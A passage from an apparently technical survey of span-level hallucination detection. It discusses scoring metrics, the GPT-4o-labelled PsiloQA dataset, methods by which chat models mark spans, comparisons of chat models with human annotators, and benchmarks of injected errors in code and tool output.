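Span Coverage F1 also heavily penalizes spans that are slightly too long. A detector that marks ", cost $4 million", with the comma, gets no more credit for that span than one that wrongly marks the date, which is correct. This matters for prompted models, which mark some spans too long and others too short. Huang and Lane found that when a prompted GPT-5-mini marked too much, its spans were on average 23 words longer than the gold spans, and when it marked too little, they were 31 words shorter. Many of its apparent mistakes were disagreements about boundaries, but Span Coverage F1 gives credit only for those where the marked span was too short.

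### The highest meaningful score

Four teams beat the average annotator's IoU of 0.56 on the same English answers, so that average isn't a meaningful upper limit for detectors. This doesn't show that their systems are better than people at finding errors, because a majority vote evens out individual habits, and a detector that always makes the most common choice will beat most individuals. In the example with three annotators, a detector that marks "$4 million" and "four" gets an IoU of 1 against the hard label. Annotator B also gets 1, but A gets 0.74 and C gets 0.56.

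A better ceiling would be the score of one panel's majority labels against a second panel's. A system that scores above that is probably matching the habits of the particular annotators. The English data have enough annotators to estimate this ceiling by splitting them into two groups of about five. This would be harder in the other languages, because with only three annotators, one person changing their mind can change a hard label. The same people usually marked both the validation and test answers, so a system tuned on the validation set can pick up habits that help on the test set.

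Huang and colleagues claimed "better-than-human accuracy". They had labelled the English validation answers themselves and averaged an IoU of 0.43 against the official labels, while their best system scored 0.57. But they acknowledge that they didn't have the exact pages the official annotators used and may have followed different guidelines. Their result mainly shows how much two groups of careful people can differ when they work under different conditions.

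Annotator disagreement explains only part of why some answers are hard for detectors. Within each language, the correlation between annotator agreement on an answer and detectors' IoU on it was between 0.16 and 0.37. Detectors also failed on many errors that annotators agreed on.

### PsiloQA's labels

Human labels in 14 languages are expensive, and Mu-SHROOM has no labelled training set. SmurfCat, the team of Rykov and colleagues, made its own, called PsiloQA. GPT-4o wrote three questions for each Wikipedia passage, and the models from the Mu-SHROOM competition answered them without the passage, to induce errors. GPT-4o then tagged the wrong words using the passage and a reference answer.

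A program discarded an answer if the tags didn't match or if GPT-4o had changed the text while copying it. GPT-OSS-120B removed refusals, questions of opinion and questions that made no sense without the passage. The filters removed 6,575 examples and left 63,792 for training, 3,355 for validation and 2,897 for testing. Rykov and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labelling cost $535. About a third of the data is in English, so labelling that part cost about $180, compared with the $3,000 they estimate for the human labels on RAGTruth's questions.

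The errors are quite uniform. About 50,000 answers have exactly one unsupported span, about 14,000 have none, and most spans are shorter than five words. A typical case is a short factual question with one wrong name or number in the answer. A detector could do fairly well by finding the phrase that answers the question and comparing it with the passage, but this method would help less on a long summary.

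These are the average IoU scores over the 14 languages:

| Detector | How it was adapted | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| mmBERT-base | fine-tuned on PsiloQA | 0.623 |
| ModernBERT-base | fine-tuned on PsiloQA | 0.586 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | prompt with three examples | 0.383 |
| LettuceDetect, base | fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 0.372 |
| GPT-4o, checking claims | prompt | 0.240 |

mmBERT is a multilingual relative of ModernBERT with 307 million parameters, about 1% as many as the Qwen model. It won easily on IoU, but Qwen came closer on average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks the characters instead of where it draws the boundaries. The averages there were 0.75 and 0.65, and Qwen was ahead in German and Chinese. Qwen's difficulty therefore seems to have been partly with boundaries.

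GPT-4o's score of 0.24 is the strangest, because the same model made the gold labels. When it made them, it tagged the words directly and had the reference answer to help. When tested as a detector, it had to split each answer into separate claims and check them one by one, and a program then marked words that appeared mostly in unsupported claims. The score shows that claim checking is a poor way to locate short spans, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would do with a suitable prompt.

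### Support or the labeller's habits

A detector trained and tested on GPT-4o's labels gets credit for copying GPT-4o's mistakes. Rykov and colleagues had three people label 100 of the English test answers, using the same general instructions as GPT-4o. Pairs of annotators had an average IoU of 0.77, and GPT-4o had 0.71 with the union of the annotators' marks. That is good agreement, but nobody did the same check in the other 13 languages. A detector that reproduced GPT-4o's labels perfectly would score 1 on PsiloQA but only about 0.71 against the annotators' combined marks. mmBERT already scores 0.71 against GPT-4o in English, so much of any further gain could come from imitating GPT-4o more closely.

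Mu-SHROOM is a good test of whether mmBERT learned more from PsiloQA's labels than GPT-4o's quirks, because humans labelled it but little else differs. Both datasets use questions from Wikipedia and answers from the same models. With no human labels in its training, mmBERT averaged 0.572 on Mu-SHROOM, only 0.05 below its score on PsiloQA. If it had mostly learned GPT-4o's quirks, its score would probably have dropped much more. Among the teams that entered all 14 languages, mmBERT would have placed fifth, just behind SmurfCat, and in German its 0.64 beat the winner's 0.62. It may have had an advantage over the teams if its input included the reference page, which they had to find.

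Training on all the languages together also helped more on the human labels than on GPT-4o's. The average score was 0.11 higher on Mu-SHROOM and 0.08 higher on PsiloQA than with a separate model for each language. German, which has only about 1,500 examples in PsiloQA, rose from 0.38 to 0.64 on Mu-SHROOM, while English, which has nearly 23,000, didn't improve. Apparently, some of what the model learned from the other languages about comparing an answer with a passage carried over to German.

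mmBERT's results also show signs of GPT-4o's labelling habits. On Mu-SHROOM, mmBERT scored 0.49 in Swedish, below the 0.54 for marking everything, and 0.38 in Chinese, against 0.48. Annotators in these languages marked about half of the text, while GPT-4o's spans are mostly a few words long. In Swedish, mmBERT still had an average precision of 0.75, so it probably ranked many of the right characters highly but marked too few of them.

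Rykov and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels as training data. They trained mmBERT on the English part of PsiloQA, on RAGTruth's questions, or on both, and tested it on three other datasets. One of these, HalluEntity, consists of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and labeled by humans.

| Training data | Labeller | FavaBench | HalluEntity | Mu-SHROOM, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
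| RAGTruth questions | people | 0.145 | 0.281 | 0.403 |
| PsiloQA, English | GPT-4o | 0.143 | 0.308 | 0.585 |
| Both | both | 0.149 | 0.255 | 0.559 |

Much of PsiloQA's large lead on Mu-SHROOM probably comes from having similar questions and answers and more than four times as many training examples. On the other two sets, the labeller made little difference, and no version did well. Adding the human labels to GPT-4o's lowered the IoU on two of the three sets. An encoder trained on PsiloQA did badly on RAGTruth, probably because RAGTruth has longer texts, different kinds of error and its own rules about empty fields.

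## Chat models as annotators: how they point at text and how far they agree with people

GPT-4o labelled all of PsiloQA for an estimated $535, a low cost that helps explain why researchers want chat models to do the annotators' job. But a chat model can point at a span only by writing more text. If a program can't match that text to the right characters, the model may recognise an error and still get no credit for it.

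### Three ways to point at a span

Semin and colleagues sort the existing methods into three families, called tagging, indexing and matching. For the invented bridge answer, a perfect reply would look like this in each:

| Method | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Tagging | `The bridge opened in 1932, <error>cost $4 million</error> and carries <error>four</error> rail lines.` |
| Indexing | `[27:42]` and `[55:59]` |
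| Matching | `"cost $4 million"` and `"four"` |

Tagging uses the format from *USB* with different tags. Matching is the usual format, in which the model lists quotations and a program searches for them. In indexing, the model gives each span's start position and the position just after its end, counting characters from zero.

Tagging and matching both depend on exact copying, but chat models tend to tidy up text as they copy it. They fix typing errors, change capital letters and sometimes correct false statements. In an example from Semin and colleagues, Llama 3.3 quoted "Saint - Gaudens" as "Saint-Gaudens", without the spaces around the hyphen, so the search found nothing. Such changes are a particular problem for detecting unsupported spans, because the model has to copy the wrong words exactly. For example, a model that writes "two rail lines" when copying the bridge answer has corrected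 the error it was supposed to mark.

A model that marks a span by its character positions doesn't have to copy the text, but it does have to count characters. It processes tokens that are often several characters long, and learns only indirectly how many characters each one has. When Gemma 4 31B had to mark an error in a Czech translation, it gave positions that started in the middle of one word and ended in the middle of another. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had four models give both the positions and the text of each translation error. At least 80% of each model's positions didn't match the text it quoted, so the researchers discarded the positions and searched for the quotations.

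One remedy is to write each word's position into the input, as in `0::The 4::bridge 11::opened`. With these positions, Gemma marked whole words in the Czech sentence. However, Semin and colleagues suspect that the added numbers make it harder for the model to follow the meaning.

When a quoted phrase occurs more than once, a simple search picks the first occurrence. The model can be prompted to give the occurrence number as well. It then has to count again, though usually only to small numbers.

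### LogitMatch

Semin and colleagues also devised a way to prevent misquotation. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the scores determine which token is likely to come next. Their method, LogitMatch, blocks most of the tokens while the model is writing a quotation. It has three modes:

1. In default mode, the model writes freely. It uses this mode for everything outside the quotations.
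2. When the model begins a quotation, LogitMatch switches to select mode and allows only tokens that occur in the text being checked. The model picks one of them as its starting point.
3. In copy mode, the model can either continue with the next token of the text or close the quotation. Closing it returns the model to default mode.

If the model starts with "cost" in the bridge answer, it can stop there or continue to "cost $4 million", but it can't write "cost 4 million dollars". A model may split a word into different tokens when writing it than when reading it, so LogitMatch accepts any token that fits the next few characters.

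The method needs access to a model's logits, so it works with models that researchers run themselves but not with GPT-5-mini, which doesn't expose its logits. It also doesn't show which occurrence of a repeated phrase the model means, and the model can still pick the wrong words even when it quotes them exactly.

### Scores by method

Semin and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks: finding names of people, places and organisations in 13 languages, grammatical errors in learners' English, errors in translations from English into nine languages, and words that fit a given pattern in random sequences. None of these tasks tests whether a source supports a text. Translation comes closest, because the model has to compare the text with its original. But every translation in the test contained an error, so the scores don't measure how often a model flags errors in a correct translation.

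Each cell below gives the F1 score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning, then that of GPT-5-mini. The score gives credit for overlapping characters only if the category is correct, such as "minor" or "major" for a translation error.

| Method | Names | Grammar | Translation errors | Pattern lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 73.3 / 74.3 | 27.2 / 37.4 | 10.2 / 12.2 | 40.2 / 73.0 |
| Indexing | 19.1 / 38.3 | 10.4 / 7.7 | 7.5 / 8.0 | 34.1 / 48.8 |
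| Indexing, positions in the input | 33.7 / 78.9 | 11.0 / 27.1 | 7.5 / 11.3 | 45.4 / 83.2 |
| Matching | 74.1 / 79.0 | 12.1 / 22.4 | 11.4 / 12.1 | 42.8 / 48.4 |
| Matching, with occurrence number | 73.0 / 79.5 | 15.4 / 26.7 | 11.9 / 12.3 | 70.1 / 76.4 |
| LogitMatch | 73.3 / – | 17.4 / – | 11.2 / – | 40.1 / – |
| LogitMatch, with occurrence number | 72.4 / – | 21.3 / – | 11.8 / – | 68.6 / – |

Plain indexing did badly on almost every task. Writing the positions into the input made it competitive for GPT-5-mini on every task except grammar, but helped the smaller Qwen model much less. Occurrence numbers made a big difference to pattern lookup, a task Semin and colleagues designed to contain many repeats, but little difference to names or translations.

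LogitMatch helped Qwen3-8B with grammar but not with the other tasks. On names, it slightly improved Gemma 4 31B's results and slightly worsened those of the three other open models. The grammar and name texts had spaces around punctuation, which models tend to remove when they quote. The translations had normal spacing, and LogitMatch scored about the same on them as ordinary matching. Generated summaries and answers usually have normal spacing too, so the method would probably add little for a model that already quotes accurately. It would be more useful with a model that often misquotes, as GPT-4o-mini did when it had to quote evidence, but that model runs on OpenAI's servers.

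Tagging was the most consistent method and clearly the best for grammar. Public datasets for grammar and names often contain tags, so the models may have had practice with this format. It also produces the longest replies. For a text of n characters with m spans of average length l, Semin and colleagues estimate the length of a reply in characters:

tagging: n + 28m

indexing: 17m

matching: 13 + m(29 + l)

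The average translation has 250 characters and 2.2 error spans of 13.7 characters each. For such a translation, the reply would be about 310 characters long with tagging, 107 with matching and 37 with indexing. Only the tagged reply gets longer as the text does, so tagging produces a relatively long reply when a long answer has few errors.

Letting Qwen3-8B reason first solved much of the mechanical problem of marking spans. Its indexing score for names rose from 19.1 to 69.8, and its tagging score for pattern lookup rose from 40.2 to 89.4. But it sometimes counted characters one by one until it reached the 16,384-token limit without answering. Reasoning made almost no difference on translation errors, where the tagging score fell slightly from 10.2 to 9.8. The harder part of that task seems to be judging what counts as an error and how serious it is. When Semin and colleagues ignored the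 difference between minor and major errors, scores roughly doubled but were still low.

### Six chat models and 45 crowdworkers

The study that formally defined the task also compares chat models with human annotators. Its first version, *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), has three tests. The one closest to detecting unsupported spans uses reports of about five sentences that four language models wrote from structured data (weather forecasts, phone specifications and football results). Kasner and colleagues downloaded new data so that the models tested as annotators could not have seen it in training. The main test set has 1,200 reports.

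The researchers recruited crowdworkers whose first language was English and gave 230 of them a tutorial and five reports to annotate. To qualify, a worker needed an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' own annotations. Fifty workers passed and 45 took part. Each report had at least one annotator, and 475 had a second, which let the researchers measure how well the workers agreed.

There were six categories: contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. The first two correspond to unsupported spans, while "incoherent" and "repetitive" are about style. Annotators were told to mark the longest continuous span, meaning the whole fact instead of one word. Mu-SHROOM's annotators had the opposite instruction, so a model that did well on one dataset could lose points on the other for marking spans the same way.

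The six chat models received the same guidelines and returned quotations in JSON. Kasner and colleagues chose to locate each span by matching its quotation to the text, because the models rarely misquoted in preliminary tests and repeated phrases seldom caused problems.

### The gamma score

Besides F1, Kasner and colleagues report gamma, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. A program pairs up the two annotators' spans in the way that fits best, then calculates how much they differ in position and category. It compares the result with the difference it would expect if the spans were placed at random:

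gamma = 1 − (observed difference / difference expected by chance)

A gamma of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If the observed difference is 0.6 and the difference expected by chance is 0.8, gamma is 0.25. Unlike F1, gamma gives some credit when two annotators mark neighbouring words that don't overlap. But it is undefined when either annotator marks nothing, so the calculation has to skip those texts.

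| Annotator | F1, category must match | F1, any category | Gamma | Reports left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 7% |
| Crowdworkers, with each other | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 29% |

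Every model had a higher F1 with a crowdworker than two crowdworkers had with each other, but only o3-mini had a higher gamma. The skipped texts may explain part of this difference, because F1 falls when one worker marks an error and the other marks nothing, while gamma doesn't change.

Either way, agreement among the crowdworkers is a low standard for comparison. When the seven researchers who did the in-house annotation all marked the same 12 reports, their average F1 was 0.43 and their gamma 0.40. Twelve reports is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people can agree much better on this task than the crowdworkers did. Oddly, the crowdworkers had to score above 0.5 to qualify, but then agreed with each other at only 0.13. The researchers had chosen the five qualifying reports by hand, so these may have been clearer than average, or the workers may have taken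 less care once they had the job.

o3-mini's F1 also varied by subject, from 0.38 on football to 0.29 on weather and 0.11 on phones. It marked nothing in two-thirds of the phone descriptions, compared with 40% for the crowdworkers. Overall, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 marked something in nearly every report, so anyone using them as detectors would have had to check a lot of text without errors.

### What the models got wrong

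Kasner and colleagues checked some annotations by hand, because low agreement doesn't show which annotator is right. They took 18 annotations from each model on the reports written from data, 108 in total, and judged 52 (48%) completely correct. Another 14 were partly correct, 13 identified a real problem but gave it the wrong category, 26 were wrong, and 3 were impossible to decide. In a sample of 108 crowdworker annotations, 45.3% were completely correct.

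The 26 wrong annotations were spread unevenly across the models. The three reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, made only 2 of them, while GPT-4o alone made 10 and Llama 3.3 made 8.

Some of the mistakes came from misreading the data, as when one model objected that there were no wind speed measurements although there were. Other mistakes came from excessive strictness, such as treating a rounded number as misleading. The output format required the model to give its reason first, but GPT-4o sometimes wrote that a statement agreed with the data and then marked it as an error anyway.

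The researchers sampled three annotations per category for each model, so these percentages give rare categories such as "repetitive" as much weight as contradictions, which were far more common. They also checked only what the annotators had marked, so the percentages don't measure how many errors the annotators missed.

It does show that the agreement scores understate the models' accuracy. Across this test and one on propaganda, the model annotations that the researchers judged correct overlapped with the human annotations by only 51%, even ignoring category. Much of what the models correctly marked therefore counted as a false alarm. Gaps in RAGTruth's human labels had the same effect.

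Annotating 1,000 reports cost about $500 with crowdworkers, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini. Per marked span, that is about 20 cents for the crowdworkers, under half a cent for Claude and a quarter of a cent for o3-mini. A crowdworker took 129 seconds per report, o3-mini 22 and Claude 9, but DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, took 228.

### Guidelines, examples and reasoning in the prompt

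Before the main test, Kasner and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt on 84 reports they had annotated themselves. The base prompt included the guidelines, one short illustration of each error category and an instruction to give a reason for each annotation.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3: F1 | Llama 3.3: spans per report | DeepSeek-R1: F1 | DeepSeek-R1: spans per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.16 | 2.4 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
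| Without the guidelines | 0.09 | 3.4 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| Without reasons | 0.19 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| With step-by-step thinking | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| With five full examples | 0.23 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 1.4 |

Removing the guidelines nearly halved Llama's score. DeepSeek-R1's score fell less, so a reasoning model may be better at working out sensible rules on its own. Both models marked more spans without the guidelines. Most of the guidelines are about what to leave unmarked, such as subjective statements, rounded temperatures and anything the annotator isn't sure of, which would explain the increase. The lower scores also suggest that prompted models were at a disadvantage in comparisons that used very short prompts, as GPT-5 was on RAGTruth.

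Asking Llama to think step by step made it mark far too little. Its reasoning would identify a real error, then defend the text, and the error would go unmarked. The instruction hardly affected DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers anyway.

The five examples helped Llama and slightly hurt DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had also found that examples made it worse. Almaghout and colleagues found no benefit from examples in their translation tests. With only 84 reports, differences of two or three hundredths could easily be chance, but removing the guidelines or using step-by-step thinking changed Llama's results by more than that.

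### The case for prompting

Prompting requires no labelled training data, which is a great help with a new kind of text. The rules are also easy to change. If a company decides that an empty data field should mean "no", it can edit a sentence in the prompt, whereas a detector trained on RAGTruth would need new labels and more training. On these reports, the best models did at least as well as screened crowdworkers, for about 1% of the cost.

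In the first version of the paper, Kasner and colleagues argued that these benefits already outweighed the problems. They are more reserved in the abstract of the final version, published in March 2026. They still report that models make errors at a similar rate to skilled crowdworkers, but call the models' agreement with people "only moderate".

The more cautious wording fits the results better, because the models did worse when the human annotators were experts, and matching experts is a much stronger result than matching crowdworkers who barely agree among themselves. Professional translators annotated the translation test, where the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.25 between people. In the propaganda test, the experts had a gamma of 0.31 with each other, while the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, reached 0.20 with their final labels.

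Newer models still do not clearly agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Almaghout and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B against human annotations of translations from the 2023 and 2025 editions of an annual competition. On the 2023 data, the character-overlap F1 was 0.43 between people and 0.27 to 0.39 between models and people. On the 2025 data, it was again 0.43 between people, but only 0.16 to 0.18 between models and people. The tests used a single prompt, with reasoning switched off in two of the models and set to low in GPT-OSS-120B, so they probably don't show the models' best performance.

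The same experiments cast some doubt on how reliably models follow rules in their prompts. The instructions said to give a score of zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, and human annotators consistently gave them zero. The models gave them high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. A guideline is quick to change, but someone still has to check that the model follows it. Kasner and colleagues recommend testing any new set-up on a sample that experts have annotated by hand, so even a prompted detector needs some human labels.

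None of these experiments included a fine-tuned detector, so they can't show whether one would have done better on the same texts. They are more informative about how to produce labels. In two studies that Almaghout and colleagues cite, people revised a model's annotations instead of annotating from scratch. One study cut the annotation budget by 24%, and people marked 1.6 errors per passage with the model's help and 0.5 without it. The other saved up to 12% of the annotators' time. Some of the extra marks in the first study are probably errors that people would otherwise have missed, but others may be doubtful suggestions that they accepted, which was also a risk with the proofreaders who checked GenAudit's edits.

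## Code and tool output: trained detectors and large chat models outside ordinary documents

Most of the detectors described so far checked ordinary prose. Language models also write computer code and report what software tools return, where a single wrong word can do a lot of damage. For example, the line `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)` is meant to select a graphics processor in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch has no such function (the real one is `set_device`), so the program stops with an error when it reaches that line. A wrong value or condition can be worse, because the program may run normally and give a wrong result. An assistant that misreports tool output by naming the wrong failing test can send a developer to the wrong file.

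*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for finding such errors and a second version of LettuceDetect trained on it. The code answers average about 1,800 characters, while the wrong name above has only 17.

On code, a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters had a character F1 of 0.60, while a prompted chat model with 550 billion had 0.22. However, the same process produced the errors in the training and test data, which may have favoured the fine-tuned model.

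### Edit-based injection

Kovács and colleagues started from answers they knew to be correct. For code, they used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub and the fixes programmers made. They presented each fix as an assistant's answer, which could be a complete function, the changed lines, or an instruction to replace one piece of code with another. A model rewrote the problem report as a short request. The source was this request plus the relevant files from before the fix.

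Half of the answers stayed as they were. In the others, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B injected small errors. For the PyTorch line, the steps would be:

1. Gemma returns a pair of strings, the original `set_device` and the replacement `set_active_device`.
2. A program finds the original string in the answer and replaces it.
3. The program records where the new string starts and ends, here `[11:28]` if the line stands alone.

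The gold label covers only the invented name, because the rest of the call is correct. Gemma never rewrites the answer, so the program doesn't have to compare two versions to find what changed, which it had to do in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues.

The program discarded a proposed edit if the original string didn't occur exactly once in the answer, or if the replacement changed nothing or covered too much of the text. It also rejected edits that contained giveaway words such as "incorrect", or supposedly invented names that already appeared in the source. About half of the attempts on code passed these checks. Of the faulty code examples, 4,719 contain a contradiction (such as a wrong value or condition), 2,275 contain an invented name, and 2,274 contain behaviour that nobody requested.

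The benchmark has 74,285 new examples, of which 18,524 are code and 11,365 are answers about tool output, such as test results and command logs. The rest are answers about research papers, Wikipedia articles and READMEs, the introductory pages of software projects. A Qwen model wrote both the correct answers and the errors in every category except code.

### Evidence for new code

A correct fix usually contains code that is not in the source, so support means something different here than it does for a summary. To be supported, the new code must do what the user requested and call only functions that exist.

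A detector can only check that a function exists if it has the definition, which may be in another file or an outside library. For example, if the source mentioned neither `set_device` nor `set_active_device`, a detector would have no evidence for preferring one to the other. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the missing definitions to the source. They took repository definitions from the same historical version as the code and looked up library functions in Context7, an index of software documentation.

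This makes the test fairer but easier than real use. Real functions usually appear in the source and invented ones never do, so searching for each function name could find many of these errors. If the source were incomplete, the same search would flag functions that exist. Anyone using the detector would have to collect the definitions too.

Kovács and colleagues reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to flag doubtful labels. They had the flagged cases judged again blindly, then made the final decisions themselves using the code from before the fix. They tightened 235 span boundaries, dropped 23 invalid spans, changed five examples from faulty to clean and removed 23 other examples. Of 44 disputed errors, they upheld 41 and dropped three that matched the original code. This left 2,015 examples, 50.3% of them faulty. The researchers ruled only on flagged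 cases, so mistakes that Claude overlooked may remain. The training labels and the test labels for the other new sources had only automatic checks.

### Scores on code

The main detector, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, reads up to 32,768 tokens and writes a list of quotations with an error category for each. Kovács and colleagues also trained LFM2.5-8B to do the same, and an mmBERT encoder to label tokens in inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. They trained all three models on the new examples and the training data of RAGTruth and PsiloQA, the dataset of Wikipedia questions that GPT-4o labelled.

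| Detector | How it was adapted | Character precision | Character recall | Character F1 | Response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| mmBERT | fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| LFM2.5-8B | fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | prompt adapted to the task | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | prompt adapted to the task | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
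| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | general prompt | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| First LettuceDetect, large | fine-tuning on RAGTruth | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The chat models found at least half of the unsupported characters, but only about 13% of what they marked was unsupported. Even with the adapted prompt, Nemotron marked about 4.5 times as many characters as the gold labels cover.

Much of what the chat models wrongly marked was correct new code. For example, a developer might ask for a function to return an empty list when it finds no files, and the answer might add `if not files: return []`. This is what the developer wanted, but it isn't in any existing file, so a chat model that looks only for a matching passage will flag it. The general prompt may have encouraged this, because it calls the context "the only trusted evidence" and its list of errors includes behaviour that the context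 never states. But the adapted prompt raised Nemotron's precision only from 0.11 to 0.13, so the general prompt's wording can't be the whole explanation.

The chat models' response-level F1 scores are also poor, close to the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging every answer without reading the code. The model page for the new detector, *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, reports a balanced accuracy of about 0.50 for the chat models, which is no better than guessing. With the adapted prompts, their F1 scores imply a slightly better balanced accuracy of at least 0.55.

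Detectors trained on documents failed in much the same way, and training helped only when it included code. The first LettuceDetect had the lowest character F1 in the table. Four detectors that judge whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.67 at response level, no better than flagging every answer, and one of them, MiniCheck, did flag every answer.

Kovács and colleagues put no worked examples in the chat models' prompts and tested no proprietary chat model on code. A stronger model given a few examples of acceptable new code might do much better.

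### Documents and tool output

GPT-OSS-120B did far better on documents, even with the general prompt. These are the character F1 scores:

| Source of the answers | Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned | mmBERT, fine-tuned | GPT-OSS-120B, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Research papers | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| READMEs | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
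| Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

On research papers, GPT-OSS-120B even beat the trained encoder. In all three kinds of document, the source should contain every claim in the answer, so looking for a matching passage works reasonably well. The fine-tuned Qwen model still led by 0.15 to 0.20. Some of that lead probably comes from learning how short the gold spans are, since the prompt doesn't include an instruction to keep spans short.

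GPT-OSS-120B's score of only 0.33 on tool output is harder to explain. An answer about a test log should repeat the log's contents, so the problem with new code doesn't arise. Many of the errors are a single wrong count, version or file name. If the model marks the whole sentence around a wrong number, most of the characters it marks will be false alarms. That may account for part of the gap, but Kovács and colleagues don't report the model's precision on tool output.

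### Training and testing on the same kind of error

The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of errors from the same injection process that produced the test errors. They could have learned what sort of replacements Gemma tends to make and how much text it changes, as well as how to check an answer against its source.

The code data may contain another shortcut. Programmers wrote the correct code and Gemma wrote the errors, so a detector could score well by noticing where a language model had changed a person's code. That would not help with a real assistant's answer, where the model wrote everything. Nobody has tested whether the detectors do this. The document answers are less prone to this problem because Qwen wrote both their correct and incorrect parts.

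Kovács and colleagues used different repositories for training and testing, and never included both a clean and a faulty version of the same fix. These precautions stop a detector from memorising particular fixes, but it can still learn patterns in how the faults were injected.

They also tested the detector on RAGTruth, whose errors occurred naturally. The fine-tuned Qwen model had a higher response-level F1 than the first LettuceDetect (0.818 against 0.792) but a slightly lower character F1 (0.574 against 0.589). On PsiloQA, its average IoU over 14 languages was 0.689, compared with 0.623 for the mmBERT detector of Rykov and colleagues, though the scoring methods may differ, according to the model page.

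These results show that one model can learn to check code without becoming much worse at checking prose. They are only weak evidence that training on injected errors helps a model detect natural ones, because the training data included examples from RAGTruth and PsiloQA. Training the detector without RAGTruth and testing it on RAGTruth would be a better test.

Other studies have tested this kind of transfer more directly, with mixed results. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into human-written peer reviews of research papers. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B reached a token-level F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.58 for a prompted GPT-5.2. When a different model injected the test errors, the trained detectors' scores changed by at most 0.02, so they hadn't merely learned one model's wording. But the injection instructions stayed the same, so the detectors could still have learned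 features common to all the injected errors.

Lin and colleagues then checked 1,161 real reviews by hand and found 20 genuine errors. A detector trained only on injected errors caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. The detector had therefore learned something useful about real errors. But if that rate is per review, it also raised about 250 false alarms, and a person would have to read more than a dozen flagged reviews, on average, to find one with a genuine error.

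Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found less transfer in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. Fine-tuning two Qwen3 models on injected errors improved detection on their own test data and on outside Chinese texts, but reduced it on outside English texts and records of AI agents at work. The outside texts also contained errors deliberately injected using models, so even a change in the injection process can reduce performance. For factual texts, the detectors had to rely on the models' own knowledge instead of a supplied source, so their results are only loosely comparable with LettuceDetect's.

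Qiu and colleagues also compared 14 prompted models on injected and natural errors. The correlation between models' accuracy on injected errors and their accuracy on natural ones was 0.95 for English texts but only 0.17 for agent records. Injected errors may therefore be a reasonable way to rank models on prose but a poor one for agent records, although the correlation for F1 on agent records was higher, at 0.69.

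Another test for code uses natural errors. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation*, Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues (2026) compared faulty model-written programs with correct solutions and labelled the lines that differed. They scored how well each detector ranked the faulty lines above the others. Random ranking averaged 0.26, three prompting methods 0.24 to 0.31, and a trained CodeBERT encoder 0.47. The best detector reached 0.68 by using the internal activity of the model that wrote the code, which an outside checker often can't access.

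Training therefore helped even with errors that nobody had injected. But the models that wrote the code were small and old, the prompts were basic, and comparing programs line by line can label a valid alternative solution as wrong. The experiment supports the direction of the result from Kovács and colleagues more than its size.

### ToolHACE

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test on tool output. Its dataset has 48,741 dialogues in which an assistant calls a tool, such as a colour converter or a stock-price service, and then answers the user. An answer can contradict the tool's output, add unsupported details, or offer to do something that no available tool can do. It can also omit something the user needs, but an omission has no span to mark.

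The errors came from three sources:

- **Edits by a language model.** GPT-OSS-120B changed the tool output or the answer to create a particular type of error.
- **Edits by a program.** A script replaced or deleted values in the tool output. A smaller language model helped where the edit required new sentences.
- **Natural answers.** Four fairly small models answered 2,500 of the users' questions with the correct tool output in front of them.

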